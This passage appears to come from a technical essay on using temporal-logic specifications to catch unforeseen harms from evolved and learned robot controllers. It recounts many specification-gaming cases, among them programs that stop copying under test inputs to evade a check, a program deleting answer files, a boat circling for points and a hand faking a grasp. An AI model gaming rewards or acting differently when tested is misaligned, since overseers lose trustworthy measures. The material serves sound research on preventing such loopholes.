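The statistical bound depends heavily on the distribution of scenarios. Suppose a child runs across the corridor in one scenario out of a thousand, and the delivery robot hits the child every time. Its failure probability is only 0.1%, so a certificate with ε = 1% would be correct. The robot would also have a 63% chance of passing 459 runs, because that is the chance that none of them includes a child. The designer can define a second distribution in which a child runs across in every scenario and require a separate certificate for it. A reachability proof avoids this problem if its limits include running children, but safety may be impossible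 to prove with limits that wide.

Neither certificate covers harms the formula leaves out, and both may fail to hold if the real machine differs from the model. The landing-aircraft proof, for example, assumes the controller receives exact measurements of speed, angle and height. Verdier and colleagues left out the measurement errors included in the original version of this test, although they say their method could handle them.

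A designer can at least find out how much model error a controller tolerates. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, search for small changes to the machine or its environment that cause a violation. In their example, a controller balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The formula requires the pole's angle and the cart's position to stay within limits. With a 1 kg cart and a 10 N push, the controller keeps the pole upright, but with a 20 N push, the pole falls.

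Zhang and colleagues look for the smallest deviation from the expected values that causes a violation, since small deviations are more likely in practice. Violations under drastic changes are easy to find and not very informative. The search has two layers. The lower layer takes a particular change, such as a push of 14 N, and looks for the run with the lowest robustness. The upper layer uses that robustness score to choose the next change to try, looking for smaller changes that still cause a violation. In preliminary tests on both conventional and learned controllers, the search found small changes that led to violations.

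For the delivery robot, the changes could include a heavier parcel, worn brakes or a delay in the camera. Suppose the search finds that the robot comes too close to people once its braking distance grows by 15%. The designer can then evolve the controller again with weaker brakes in the model, or have the robot measure its braking distance and stop working before the increase reaches 15%. Such a figure is only an upper limit on what the controller tolerates, because the search may have missed a smaller change that also causes a violation.

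## Which unforeseen harms a formula can catch

Suppose the delivery robot carries soup on an open tray, and a small motor can keep the tray level. Two evolved controllers, L and T, drive the same path at the same speeds. L uses the motor, but T leaves it off, so soup spills onto the floor whenever the robot brakes, and someone may slip on it. Both controllers score 0.2 for G[0,20] (d ≥ 0.5) ∧ F[0,20] (g ≤ 0.3), because neither distance depends on the tray.

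If fitness is robustness alone, the robot that levels the tray (L) and the robot that spills are equally fit. If fitness also subtracts 0.001 per joule used, and levelling the tray takes 50 J, L scores 0.05 lower and selection favours the robot that spills.

### Signals the formula does not use

The example follows from a general argument:

1. Robustness depends only on the signals that the formula's predicates use.
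2. Two traces that agree on those signals therefore have the same robustness.
3. If a harm shows only in other signals, a harmful run and an otherwise identical harmless one get the same score.
4. Any other term in the fitness, such as energy or speed, then decides which controller survives.

If two traces have identical values at every moment for every signal a formula uses, they have the same robustness for that formula. The proof is by induction. The claim holds for the simplest formulas, and it still holds after each way of building a larger one.

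- **Predicates:** A margin such as d − 0.5 comes from the signals at one moment, so equal signals give equal margins.
- **Not, and, or:** Suppose the parts of a formula have equal scores on both traces at every moment. Changing the sign, or taking the smaller or larger score, gives equal results.
- **Always, eventually, until:** The same holds for the minimums and maximums that these operators take over a time window.

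Every formula consists of predicates and a finite number of these operators, so the claim holds for all formulas.

Another robustness measure would not distinguish L from T, because the smoothed, averaged and time-based versions are all computed from the same predicates. Combining several scenarios does not distinguish them either if the two controllers match in each one. If the formula is a constraint, both controllers satisfy it, and the objective determines which is selected. A certificate for the formula would also apply to both.

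Li and colleagues similarly chose not to track the bread in their toaster formula, which refers to the gripper's position and how far open it is. The score would be the same if the slice slipped out on the way, as long as the arm and gripper moved as usual. Their ten successful trials therefore provide evidence missing from the score.

Unforeseen harms often involve a change in the signals a formula uses, and the formula can catch such a harm if the change breaks one of its limits. For example, a robot carrying soup can spill it by braking hard, and hard braking shows in the speed v. A formula that limits how quickly v may change would prevent some spills even if its author never thought of soup.

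### Unexpected routes to a named harm

The robot that backs into someone trivially satisfies the camera-based braking rule, but it violates d ≥ 0.5 if the simulator measures distance in every direction. The clearance requirement can catch this collision even if nobody foresaw a robot driving backwards, because it applies however the robot gets too close. A list of forbidden manoeuvres would miss any manoeuvre not on it.

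A formula can catch a harm only if the simulator represents the outcome correctly. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the researchers who ran them. In one, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with low mechanical stress as part of the goal. The search almost immediately found solutions that scored as near-perfect because they produced forces too large for the computer to store, which the simulator sometimes recorded as zero.

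A formula that limited the force would have accepted those runs, because the simulator calculated the force incorrectly. A limit on the brake pressure that the software could apply would probably have excluded them, since it does not rely on that calculation. An engineer could have written that limit beforehand from the equipment's rating, without suspecting a fault in the simulator.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure among 26 accounts from across machine learning. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber used CMA-ES to evolve a controller for the video game Doom. The controller practised inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game, and found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting fireballs or made fireballs vanish as they formed. These movements did not work in the real game. "No fireball ever hits the player" would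 be the right requirement, but it has to be checked on traces from the real game.

Both collections contain cases chosen for being surprising, so they show what kinds of failure occur but not how often. For each case, we can ask whether a formula would have prevented the failure.

### Quantities without a limit and quantities nobody records

The delivery robot's clearance-and-goal formula sets no speed limit, so a robot that passes half a metre from someone at 3 m/s satisfies it. Because the simulator already records speed in the trace, adding G[0,20] (v ≤ 1) is enough to catch this behaviour.

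The formal specifications for an evolved optical system in Lehman and colleagues' collection had the same kind of gap. The system met all of them and performed twice as well as the best earlier designs, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. A limit on lens thickness would have been easy to write and would have excluded the design. Presumably nobody wrote one because no human designer would propose such a lens.

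Sometimes the people with the relevant knowledge did not write the objective. Dharna and colleagues describe a controller, trained by reinforcement learning, that kept the plasma in a fusion reactor stable for two seconds. It used magnetic coils meant for another purpose, and using them this way put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to use this strategy again, so the team retrained the controller without access to those coils.

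A limit on the current in those coils would have caught the problem, because the controller's commands show how it uses them. The physicists could have written the limit beforehand, since they already knew that using the coils this way was a bad idea. But their own controllers had never used them that way, and the specification did not include the limit.

If the simulator treats the robot, tray and soup as one solid box, no formula can refer to a spill. Someone first has to add a model of the soup, or at least record the tray's tilt and acceleration, and they will do so only if they have already thought of spills.

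A recorded signal can also be a poor substitute for the quantity that matters. In another account from Dharna and colleagues, people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and judged which clip came closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be holding the object. A requirement that the object be at least 5 cm above the table for one second would have exposed this. The researchers could easily have written that requirement for a simulated object, but they were testing whether human judgement could replace such definitions. They added visual cues to make depth easier to judge.

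### Harm after the run or outside the tests

The delivery robot might stop in front of a fire door at second 20. The run would still end with the parcel delivered and everybody safe, because the stop causes harm only if a fire breaks out. A longer simulation would not reveal the harm unless some scenario included a fire. A designer who has thought about fire doors could easily forbid the position itself, by requiring that the robot never stop within a metre of one.

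In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an electronic circuit that produced a steady 25 kHz wave. As Dharna and colleagues recount, one circuit earned a near-perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. The fitness function sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles of the intended wave, and the received signal was steady enough for that long.

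A requirement that the frequency stay within 1% of 25 kHz for a full second would probably have excluded this circuit. An engineer could have written it without thinking of radio, because a useful oscillator has to hold a steady frequency. But a receiver tuned to a steadier signal would still have passed, and catching it would require a test in a shielded box.

Lehman and colleagues describe a circuit evolved by Adrian Thompson that distinguished perfectly between two frequencies, but only at the laboratory's temperature and on the chip used in the search. The requirement was adequate, but the test conditions were too narrow. Testing each candidate at several temperatures and on several chips would have exposed the dependence, and engineers commonly state an operating temperature range in advance.

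In one experiment, Charles Ofria wanted to prevent self-copying computer programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. The system moved each mutant into a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs evolved to stop copying when they received the test environment's fixed inputs.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Some programs got around this by performing the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing. Seven independent tests would have reduced that chance to below 1%, but Ofria took the more direct approach of tracking copying rates in the normal environment. The original requirement did not need to change. For a robot, the equivalent is to keep checking its behavior against the formula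 after deployment.

### Harms that no single run shows

Suppose the delivery robot sometimes blocks the corridor, and the formula limits each person's wait to 10 seconds. People who walk unaided wait 2 seconds, but wheelchair users wait 9. Every run satisfies the formula, and the unequal treatment appears only when someone compares runs.

No formula about single runs can express the missing requirement. Such a formula would have to accept a robot that makes everyone wait 2 seconds and one that makes everyone wait 9, since both robots treat people equally. It would therefore accept a run in which someone who walks unaided waits 2 seconds and a run in which a wheelchair user waits 9. The unfair robot produces only these two kinds of run, so the formula would accept that robot too.

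In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) gave such requirements that name and a general theory. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if all the system's traces are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable *sets* of traces, so whether one trace is acceptable can depend on the others. One of their examples is a limit of one second on the average response time over all runs, which allows a slow run if enough other runs are fast. Requiring each run to average under a second would be stricter.

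HyperSTL extends signal temporal logic in this direction. In the form given in *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties* (2025), it adds names for traces, the phrases "for all traces" and "there is a trace", and predicates that can refer to several traces at once. If w is the time that the person has waited so far, a fairness requirement could read

for all matched traces π₁ and π₂: G[0,20] ( |w(π₁) − w(π₂)| ≤ 1 )

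where "matched" means that the scenarios differ only in whether the person uses a wheelchair.

An evolutionary search could score this by running each scenario twice. The margin for each pair of runs is 1 minus the largest difference in waiting time, and the controller's score is its lowest margin over all pairs. The unfair robot scores −6. A robot that makes everyone wait 9 seconds gets the best possible score, 1, so the designer still needs the limit on individual waits.

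Exact matching is often impossible outside a simulator, but a requirement can compare probabilities instead. *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2019) develops a probabilistic version of the logic. One of its examples concerns fairness between two servers that receive work from a shared system. If one server becomes overloaded at a certain time in one run, the second server should be about equally likely, in other runs, to become overloaded much earlier or much later than that time. The formula limits the difference between these two probabilities and requires the limit to hold for nearly every choice of the first run.

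Like the statistical certificates described earlier, their test needs only sample runs. A few hundred samples were enough for bounds at 99% confidence on large server networks and on a model of a Toyota engine controller. The engine test compared runs with slightly different engine parameters to measure how much the response time varied.

In *HypRL*, Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025) showed that a requirement on several traces can also guide a search. They defined robustness for hyperproperties and used it as a reward in reinforcement learning. In one task, a firefighting robot and a medical robot had to stay within two cells of each other, and the medical robot could not enter a burning cell until the firefighting robot had put out the fire. Their method performed better on such tasks than the methods they compared it with. The traces were the paths of two cooperating robots, so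 the experiment does not test fairness between groups of people.

Hyperproperties can express the requirement, but someone still has to think of comparing wheelchair users with other people, and the simulator has to represent the difference between them.

### How far formal requirements close loopholes

Li and colleagues argue that improvised rewards fail to capture complex tasks, so a learning robot can exploit them. They repeat an example of an office robot that earns a reward each time it cleans up a mess and so may learn to make messes first. A formula such as "the floor eventually becomes clean and stays clean" removes that incentive because it depends on the state of the floor rather than the number of messes cleaned up.

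Dharna and colleagues recount how researchers trained a controller to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. The requirement "the boat eventually crosses the finish line" would have ruled out this behaviour. The researchers could have written it without foreseeing the circling, since they knew the aim was to finish.

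Several of the evolved cases in Lehman and colleagues' collection also look preventable:

| What evolved | Requirement that would have excluded it | Could someone have written it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Creatures meant to walk grew tall and fell over, which gave them a high average speed | In every two-second stretch, the creature moves forward | Yes, it describes walking |
| Creatures meant to jump swung one end of a long body upwards as they fell | At some moment, every part of the body is at least 5 cm off the ground | Yes, it defines a jump |
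| A program meant to sort a list returned an empty one | The output is in order and contains the same items as the input | Yes, it defines sorting |
| A program deleted the files with the correct answers, which gave it a perfect score | The program never changes files outside its own folder | Yes, as a general security rule |
| Robots in a video game walked up walls instead of around them | The robot always stays on the floor | Yes, but it would have seemed unnecessary |
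| A player of a board game with an unlimited board made very distant moves, which crashed its opponents | Every move is near an earlier one | Probably only by someone who knew how the opponents stored the board |

Temporal logic is useful mainly for the walking creatures, because a condition on every two-second stretch detects behaviour that a ten-second average hides. In most of the other rows, the improvement comes from defining the task more carefully, which a designer could also do in an ordinary fitness function. The test that accepted the empty list, for example, was already a precise logical condition, but it defined the task incompletely.

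These requirements also look more obvious now than they did at the time. Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know the outcome. In the jumping experiment, for example, Peter Krcah first rewarded the greatest height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures evolved into motionless towers. He tried to close that loophole by rewarding the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, but this led to the creatures that swung one end upwards, with scores nearly ten times as high as before.

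A formula with the right structure can also fail because of one of its predicates. In the dungeon game NetHack, one task amounts to "eventually stand next to the Oracle", a character several levels down. According to Dharna and colleagues, a controller succeeded in 40% of attempts without leaving the first level. It ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which make other monsters change their appearance at random, then waited until a monster next to it looked like the Oracle. Requiring the player not to be hallucinating would have excluded this trick. An expert player might have thought to add that requirement, but none of the earlier algorithms tested on the task had found the trick.

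Li and colleagues' claim therefore holds for loopholes that arise when a designer turns a requirement into a score. Robustness computes the score automatically from the requirement, and the score's sign correctly shows whether the requirement is met. It does not close loopholes in the requirement itself or in the signals its predicates use.

### Dirt under the rug

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested the cleaning robot in a controlled experiment on a grid of 25 cells with four pieces of dirt and a bin. The robot could pick up dirt and carry it to the bin, or cover it with a rug. A sensor counted the cells that did not look dirty, so a covered cell counted as clean. The true measure of success was the number of pieces that reached the bin.

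Osei first compared two hand-written strategies on 20 random layouts, one that covered the dirt and one that took it to the bin. Their sensor scores were almost identical, at 24.0 and 23.9, but the first strategy delivered no dirt and the second delivered 3.6 pieces on average. Osei then trained a controller on a single layout, using reinforcement learning with the sensor's count as the reward. The controller covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none.

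"Eventually no cell looks dirty" would not have helped, because a robot can satisfy it with rugs. The requirement that does help forbids covering dirt and forbids ending the run with dirt still on board. Osei turned these two conditions into a cost of 1 per violation and proved that, in this grid,

improvement in the sensor's count = pieces delivered + cost

Any piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view is in the bin, under a rug or on the robot. If there can never be more than K pieces under rugs or on the robot, the number of pieces delivered to the bin is at least the drop in the number the sensor sees, minus K. When K = 0, the number delivered equals that drop.

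A new controller, trained with a penalty on the cost, covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. It still had a third on board at the end of the run, so the penalty had not completely removed both exploits. The penalty was also not enough without demonstrations of cleaning without the exploits, which made up half of every training batch. An earlier version gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and its deliveries fell back towards zero.

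Osei could write the right constraint beforehand because the experiment's gap was deliberate and every way to exploit it was known. If the robot could also sweep dirt under a cupboard, the sensor's count would improve without a delivery or a cost, and the equation would no longer hold. The experiment shows that a constraint can control a known gap, at least on one layout, but it doesn't show how to find unknown gaps.

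### Limits on speed, force and energy

A designer can prepare for unlisted harms by limiting quantities that many harms have in common. A 40 kg robot carries 20 joules of kinetic energy into a collision at 1 m/s but only 5 at 0.5 m/s, so a speed limit reduces the damage whether the robot hits a person, a dog or a glass door. A limit on how hard the robot brakes keeps soup from spilling and protects fragile parcels.

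Three cases that Lehman and colleagues describe suggest how much one broad requirement could catch. Simulated swimmers twitched small body parts so quickly that calculation errors pushed the swimmers forward. Jumping creatures knocked two of their own corners together, and a fault in the collision code threw them into the air. Soft robots shrank to a few cells, which made the simulator take larger time steps. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator pushed those cells back out with a force that moved the robots along.

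All three gained energy from nowhere. With some tolerance for rounding errors, the requirement "the creature's mechanical energy never rises by more than its muscles have supplied" would have exposed them. Anyone who knew basic physics could have written it without foreseeing twitching, corners or time steps. It would not have caught the tall creatures that fell over, because falling obeys conservation of energy.

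A broad limit can have a loophole. One automatic program-repair experiment capped the processor time each candidate could use, to prevent endless computation. Evolution produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time and never finished. A deadline for producing the output would have caught them. The designers could have written one, since they wanted to prevent endless running and processor use is only one symptom of it.

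Broad limits also miss harms that need little speed, force or energy. A robot can block a fire door while standing still, or record private conversations through an open office door as it drives past. Lowering the speed limit from 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s would not stop the robot from blocking the fire door, and would give it more time to record the conversations.

### Requiring familiar behaviour

A stricter approach is to allow only behaviour that people already consider safe. The designer could have someone steer the delivery robot through 200 safe runs, note the range of every recorded signal, and require evolved controllers to stay within those ranges. This would catch driving backwards, racing past people and tilting the tray, as long as none of these occurred in the 200 runs.

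It would still miss quantities that nobody records, and could miss dangerous combinations of those that are recorded. If the human driver sometimes drove at 0.9 m/s in an empty corridor and sometimes passed 0.6 m from a person at low speed, both values would be within range, so a controller that passed 0.6 m from a person at 0.9 m/s would satisfy the requirement. Limiting combinations of signals would prevent this but would need many more example runs.

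The bigger drawback is that such a requirement excludes new solutions, which are often the reason for using evolution. Simulations of a walking humanoid commonly end a run when the robot's torso drops below a certain height. This crude rule about allowed behaviour is meant mainly to save computing time after a fall. Dharna and colleagues report that when Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed it while searching for varied ways of walking, the robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground.

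Most people would not want that robot in an office corridor, but some unfamiliar solutions have been better than the familiar ones. Lehman and colleagues describe small wheeled robots that evolved to reach a light by spinning towards it. A requirement based on the textbook design, which steers towards the light with gentle corrections, would have excluded these robots, even though they coped better with high motor speeds and differences in hardware and got stuck in corners less often.

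Unfamiliar movements can also help a robot recover from damage. Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved many different gaits for a six-legged robot, including one in which it walked upside down on its elbows. When the robot was damaged, this variety let it find, in under two minutes, a gait that still worked. If the designers had permitted only normal walking, the robot would have had fewer alternatives when a leg broke.

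A designer can lessen this drawback by restricting the robot's effects on its surroundings more tightly than its methods. For the delivery robot, the specification could keep distance to people, contact force, noise and tray tilt within familiar ranges but leave wheel movements and routes free. A robot that spins down the corridor would then be acceptable if it kept its distance from people and did not spill the soup.

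## Finding the requirements that are missing

A formula that keeps the tray level is easy to write once someone realizes the soup could spill. Falsification will not reveal that requirement, because it searches only for violations of a formula the designer already has. The requirement has to come from another source, such as recordings of people doing the job well, close observation of candidate controllers, or a systematic analysis of how the machine could hurt someone.

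### Evolving a formula from demonstrations

Suppose people steer the delivery robot through 100 runs and always give others plenty of room. Nobody has written down how much room, but a program can search for a formula that describes it using the recordings. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) does this with a genetic algorithm, so here the formulas evolve. It uses the temporal logic that Li and colleagues defined for their toaster robot, which doesn't require time limits.

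Every demonstration also satisfies countless useless formulas, such as "the speed never exceeds 100 m/s". The method therefore needs other runs for comparison, and it gets them from controllers that it trains itself:

1. The genetic algorithm looks for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that as many controller runs as possible violate.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a new controller to collect as much task reward as it can while obeying that formula.
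3. The new controller's runs join the comparison set, and the method returns to step 1.

An early controller might pass people at 0.2 m, so the designer could add the formula G (d > 0.6). The next controller keeps that distance but drives too fast down the corridor. If no demonstrator exceeded 0.9 m/s, the designer can add that speed as a limit.

The fitness of a formula is

(share of controller runs that violate it) × (1 if every demonstration satisfies it, otherwise 0)

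If the formula G (d > 0.6) holds in all 100 demonstrations and fails in 80 of 100 controller runs, its fitness is 0.8. If even one demonstrator came within 0.55 m of somebody, the formula's fitness is 0. When the algorithm selects parents, it also subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the formula's size, which favours short formulas.

Each formula in the first population applies one temporal operator to one or two predicates, except for some larger random formulas. Each signal has two predicates, "above a threshold" and "below a threshold", so the delivery robot's three signals would give 18 formulas with one predicate and 72 with two. Crossover swaps branches between two formulas. One kind of mutation replaces or deletes part of a formula, and another applies an operator such as "always" to an existing part. A separate optimiser then picks the thresholds for each formula.

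Cho and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with 20 or 100 demonstrations each. In every task they knew the true requirement and hid it from the method. The table shows how often runs that fully obeyed one of the learned formulas still broke the hidden requirement:

| Hidden requirement | Runs that broke it |
|---|---|
| Avoid red regions, and avoid blue ones until reaching green | 1.3% |
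| Visit red, green and blue in that order | 18.5% |
| Press on a surface between two points and nowhere else | 0% |
| Keep a peg in contact with the hole and the gripper while inserting it | 11.2% |

In the first task, the hidden minimum distances were 0.2 from red and 0.25 from blue, and the learned ones were 0.205 and 0.267. The formula learned for the second task has the form "(…) until red", so a run that starts in the red region satisfies it immediately, without visiting green or blue. The average score does not reveal this gap.

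Obeying a learned formula in new environments proved harder. Cho and colleagues used demonstrations in which the hole for the peg was tilted by at most 10°, then tested tilts of 45° and 90°. In those tests, 63.3% of runs broke the hidden requirement, mostly by small amounts. They attribute this partly to their reinforcement learning, which trades some violations for reward. The competing methods, with one exception, broke the requirements in more than 85% of runs in the new environments.

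### What demonstrations cannot teach

The fitness function also determines which requirements the method misses. A formula gains fitness only by excluding controller runs. If none of the comparison controllers tilts the tray, "keep the tray level" excludes no runs, so the size penalty removes it. A later search that rewards saving energy may then produce the robot that spills soup. The method can learn a requirement only if the demonstrators followed it and at least one comparison controller violated it.

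It also cannot learn a requirement that a demonstrator broke. If one of the 100 human drivers parked in front of the fire door, any formula that forbids parking there has a fitness of zero.

The choice of variables is another limit, because a formula learned from d, g and v cannot include the tray's tilt. Cho and colleagues gave every method they compared the features used in the hidden requirement, including the distance between the peg and the hole. But a designer looking for an unknown requirement doesn't know which features to supply.

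The method can also learn requirements that nobody wants. If the human drivers happened to keep to the left of the corridor and the trained controllers did not, "always stay on the left" would score well. A person who reads the formula may recognise this as a habit, but nothing in the recordings distinguishes a habit from a requirement.

A single wrong sensor reading of 0.4 m in one demonstration is enough to eliminate G (d > 0.6). Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, allow for such errors by grouping each recorded run with every run that differs from it in at most k true-or-false values. For a recording of two moments and two propositions, with k = 1, the group has five members. The formula has to fit at least one run in each group. They report that their formulas came closer to the true ones than those of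 existing methods. The drawback for safety requirements is that the method may treat a brief but real violation as a sensor error.

Manganaris and colleagues point out that most research on learning specifications has tested the resulting controllers only in very simple environments. That makes it hard to say how well these methods would work with dozens of signals and people walking around.

### Keeping several candidate formulas

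When the recordings fit several formulas, a robot can plan with all of them instead of choosing one. In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, Shah, Li and Shah (2019) give each candidate formula a probability. Their "minimum regret" rule scores a run by adding the probabilities of the formulas it satisfies and subtracting those of the formulas it violates. Suppose the delivery robot's requirement is "keep clear of people" with probability 0.7, and "keep clear and also slow down near them" with probability 0.3. A run that does both scores 1, while one that only keeps clear scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An evolutionary search could use this score as fitness.

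Shah and colleagues tried it on a robot arm that had to lay a table with eight objects. The dinner plate, small plate and bowl formed a stack, so the robot had to place them in that order. An earlier program had inferred 25 candidate formulas from 30 demonstrations, and the true one was only the fourth most likely. They compared four ways of using the candidates:

| Formulas the robot tried to satisfy | Number | Runs with violations, real robot (of 20) | Runs with violations, simulation (of 20,000) |
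|---|---|---|---|
| Only the most likely | 1 | 8 | 10,080 |
| The likeliest, with at least 70% of the probability | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| The likeliest, with at least 90% of the probability | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| All, by minimum regret | 25 | 0 | 3 |

The most likely formula left out one of the ordering constraints, so a robot that used only that formula broke the constraint about half the time. The robot that used three formulas did well even though none of them was the true formula.

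Caution reduced the variety of the robot's behavior. In simulation, the robot used 1,962 different orders under minimum regret and more than 4,000 under either of the rules with three or four formulas. This loss would matter to a designer who uses evolution to find new solutions. Minimum regret can also override a requirement, because when candidates conflict, it follows the side with more probability. A 5% chance that something is a serious safety requirement therefore has little influence. The designer could multiply each probability by a weight for the severity of the harm, but would then have to choose the weights.

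The probabilities depend on how the program treats coincidences. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which each extra clause that a demonstration satisfies doubles the likelihood of the formula. After five demonstrations in which the plates happened to come before the cutlery, a formula that requires this order has gained a factor of 32 over one that does not. The reasoning is that five people would be unlikely to follow a rule by accident, but they might well share a habit. This version can also learn from runs that a person has rejected, which helps to separate habits from rules. Its inferred formulas were more than 90% similar to the true ones in a synthetic task and in table-setting. However, the method assumes that someone has supplied all the relevant propositions.

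Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, estimate such probabilities from a model of how the machine's actions lead to its next states. Their main advance was an algorithm whose computing time grows polynomially with the length of a run, rather than exponentially as a naive algorithm's does.

### Asking a person about well-chosen runs

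In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), a robot learns a specification by performing the run whose acceptability is most uncertain under its current probabilities and asking a teacher whether it was acceptable. When people taught a robot to lay a table this way, the resulting specifications were on average 86% similar to the intended one.

Roy and Huang (2026) turned this idea into a method with a proof in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. Their program lists every LTL formula up to a certain size that fits the answers so far. It then picks two formulas with different meanings and constructs a run that satisfies only one of them. The teacher accepts or rejects the run, and either answer eliminates at least one of the two formulas. If the list contains the true formula and its formulas have N different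 meanings, the program needs at most N − 1 questions.

In practice it needed far fewer questions. Over 20 targets without a simulated environment, it asked an average of 6.2 after ten initial examples, although the list could contain millions of formulas. For the delivery robot, the program might have both "slow down when the camera sees a person" and "slow down when a person is within 1.5 m" on its list. It would then show the manager a run in which the robot reverses towards somebody at full speed, which breaks only the second rule.

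Roy and Huang also measured how often random runs expose a wrong formula. In 135 trials in four simulated environments, a quicker version of their program had settled on a wrong formula. They tested each of these formulas on random runs and compared its verdicts with the teacher's. Sixty runs exposed the error in 3 of the 135 cases, and 300 runs exposed it in 21. The wrong formulas that went undetected disagreed with the true one in at most 0.2% of random runs. A manager who sees no problem in a few dozen ordinary deliveries has therefore learned little about the formula's rare mistakes.

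The proof holds only if the propositions are complete and the teacher never errs. In the experiments, a program played the teacher, and Roy and Huang assumed that they knew the size of the target formula to within one symbol. When the learner used a wrong hint to narrow its list, it found the target formula in only 43 of 80 trials in the environments, compared with all 80 without hints.

The method also can't distinguish between formulas that give the same result for every behavior possible in the training environment. In a taxi simulation, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" were equivalent because the taxi couldn't deliver a passenger without a pickup. Similarly, questions about a corridor without a fire door can't reveal a rule about fire doors.

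### Watching one second longer

Sometimes a missing requirement is obvious once someone looks at the right moment. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) presents a tool that lists the signals available in a robot simulator, lets the user write STL formulas over them, and monitors the formulas while a controller runs. The paper applies the tool to neural networks that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions.

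In one task, the robot had to put two mugs on two plates. The standard test counts a run as a success at the first moment when both mugs touch their plates in the right position, and a network named OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 47 of 50 runs. Mensah and Kress-Gazit repeated those 47 runs, let the network continue for one more second, and required the goal to hold throughout that second, which it did in only 16 runs. In one run, the gripper was still holding a mug when the mug touched the plate, and then lifted it 26.5 mm. Some of the other 31 runs may have had only a momentary interruption, so they are not necessarily all failed deliveries.

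The standard test required the robot to reach the goal but not to stay there. Specialists have known this distinction for years, and the missing requirement was easy to write as a formula, but someone had to think about what happens after the robot arrives.

In another task, the robot had to turn on a stove and put a pot on it. Mensah and Kress-Gazit limited contact forces to 140 N, following a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. OpenVLA-OFT exceeded the limit in 42 of its 49 successful runs, always while pressing the stove's button. After looking at the forces, Mensah and Kress-Gazit wrote a new requirement that allows up to 280 N as long as the force falls below 140 N within half a second. Of the 49 runs, 15 violated the new requirement.

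Unlike the old rule, the new one distinguishes a short press from a sustained one. But it applies to every contact, so it would also permit a brief 200 N push against someone's hand. Keeping 140 N as the limit for people and setting a separate limit for the button would avoid this. Whenever a designer revises a requirement after seeing a controller break it, the revision may accommodate the controller's behavior without adequately guarding against the danger.

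The tool's list of signals can prompt ideas, since a designer who sees "joint torque" on it may ask whether torque needs a limit, but it can't include a quantity that the simulator lacks. Mensah and Kress-Gazit also recommend using robustness to choose which runs to watch, because nobody can watch hundreds. This is a good way to find badly placed thresholds. For example, five runs of another network had counted as failures although both mugs were on their plates, and all five missed the threshold by less than 4 mm. Robustness is a poor guide to unlisted harms, however, because a robot that spills soup has the same robustness as one that doesn't. The designer would do better to look for these harms in runs that are unusual in signals that the formula doesn't include.

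### A separate regulator

A second person may think of checks that the designer did not. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between a designer, who trains the controller, and a regulator, who sees only its recorded runs. The regulator writes STL rules, computes how often and how badly the runs break them, and weights the rules by importance. The designer then changes the reward and trains again.

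They tried one round of this in the video game Mario Kart and one with a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot:

| Rule | Runs that satisfied it before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kart: stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% |
| Kart: return to the track within 60 steps | 8% | 99% |
| Kart: do not accelerate until a sharp turn levels out | 87% | 95% |
| TurtleBot: end sharp turns within 50 steps | 9% | 36% |
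| TurtleBot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| TurtleBot: move away from an obstacle within 50 steps | 45% | 67% |

The average gain is 39.5 percentage points. Sakano and colleagues report 43.8, which matches their results only if the rule on sharp turns gained 53 points instead of 27.

Compliance with every rule improved, but for three of the six the worst violation was as bad as before. One kart in a hundred still left the track as badly as it had previously. The gains may also overstate the effect of the regulator's feedback. The first TurtleBot controller was undertrained, and the second had a few hundred more training episodes as well as a new reward. Training a controller for the same extra time with the old reward would have separated the two effects, but Sakano and colleagues did not do this.

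One proposal is to give designers the regulator's rules during training. This saves effort, but it weakens the rules as a test. An evolutionary search that uses a rule as fitness will find controllers that satisfy its wording but not its purpose, such as a robot that backs away from an obstacle every 50 steps and immediately returns. A regulator could publish most of the rules and keep some back for testing, just as a statistical certificate requires scenarios that were not used in the search.

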